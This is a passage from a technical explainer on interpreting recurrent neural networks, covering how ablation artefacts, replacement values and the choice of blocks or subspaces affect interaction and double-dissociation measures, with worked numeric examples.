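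The analyst can also measure how far the hidden state is from normal activity. Grant and colleagues compare the states under intervention with normal states, using the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Their baseline is the distance between two samples of normal states, and all three intervention methods they tested produced larger distances. For a recurrent network, the comparison should cover each time step separately and leave out the ablated blocks, whose activity differs by design. In the example, u at step 10 is at its normal value in three of the four runs and 2.60 away from it in the fourth, so v(none) is the suspect value.

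A large distance can occur without an artefact, because later computations may ignore the direction in which the state has moved, and a genuine backup has to change its activity when it takes over. In the circuit studied by Gong and colleagues, the backup heads' output grew by 15% after the main heads were ablated. Even a slight departure can activate a hidden pathway, so a small distance doesn't guarantee safety. Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which an intervention has the expected effect in some contexts but produces a different answer in others. Their experiments used language models and small synthetic networks, none of them recurrent, so it is unknown how often these problems occur in recurrent networks.

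The replacement value affects I even when it comes from an ordinary input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of every attention head in two ways whose difference is exactly the head's interaction with the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the replacement came from the same prompt with the names swapped, and 0.51 when it came from a prompt in which no name was repeated. The second prompt differs more from the original, which allows a larger interaction. It is therefore worth repeating the four runs with several replacement values and reporting each result, especially if the sign of I changes.

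### The choice of blocks

All of these checks use a fixed division into blocks, but dividing the same network differently can change the result. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks, then compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Their double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. Negative results count as zero, and a perfect dissociation approaches 1.

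In networks with tanh units, the index was 0.00 for blocks of units selected by how much their activity varied in each task. Searching for a better assignment of units to blocks raised it only to 0.08. When the blocks were subspaces found by rotating the hidden state, the index was 0.37, and it reached 0.47 when the researchers also allowed directions that were not at right angles to each other. The trained weights were the same in every comparison.

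The interaction term depends on the partition in the same way. Suppose the linear two-unit network has self-weights of 0.9 and cross-weights of 0.05, its units start at 2 and 0, and the first unit is the output. At step 10 the output is 0.796. If each unit is a block, ablating the second leaves 0.697 and ablating the first leaves 0, so I is 0.796 - 0.697 = 0.10, which is the signal that crosses to the second unit and returns.

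Now let one block be the part that the units share and the other the difference between them. Each step multiplies the shared part by 0.95 and the difference by 0.85, and neither affects the other. They contribute 0.599 and 0.197 to the output, which sum to the full 0.796, so I is zero. The claim that "the network's parts interact" is therefore incomplete without a description of the parts.

For subspaces, that description has to include every block, because the result of ablating one block depends on how the others are chosen. Suppose the state is (3, 1) and block A is the direction (1, 0). If the other block is the direction (0, 1), removing A leaves (0, 1). If the other block is the direction (1, 1), the state is twice A plus once the other block, so removing A leaves (1, 1).

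A search over partitions can also find independence too easily, because almost any linear recurrent network can be divided into subspaces that do not exchange signals, however densely its units connect. Saha and colleagues addressed a similar concern in ten networks trained to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. The learned subspaces had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for subspaces learned from shuffled targets and 0.001 for 100 random maps per network that stretched the state by the same amounts in random directions. Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the dissociation. An analyst who selects blocks in this way should still measure I on inputs not used in the selection.

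### Double dissociation and additivity

A double dissociation compares the effects of single ablations on two tasks, whereas I requires a joint ablation on one task. Saha and colleagues ablated each learned subspace separately but not the two together. Their results for the motion and colour tasks make it possible to calculate what additivity would predict:

| Condition | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
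|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual ablated | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Both subspaces ablated (additive prediction) | 48.2% | 52.2% |

The first three rows show a clear double dissociation. That dissociation would be just as strong if motion accuracy after the joint ablation were 75% and I were therefore +27 points on that task. The residual matters to both tasks, so the two subspaces could also influence each other through it.

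Accuracy would be a poor measure for the missing run because guessing gives 50%, which is above the additive prediction for motion and only 2.2 points below the one for colour. A superadditive loss would therefore be almost undetectable on either task. The difference between the two answers' logits would avoid this floor.
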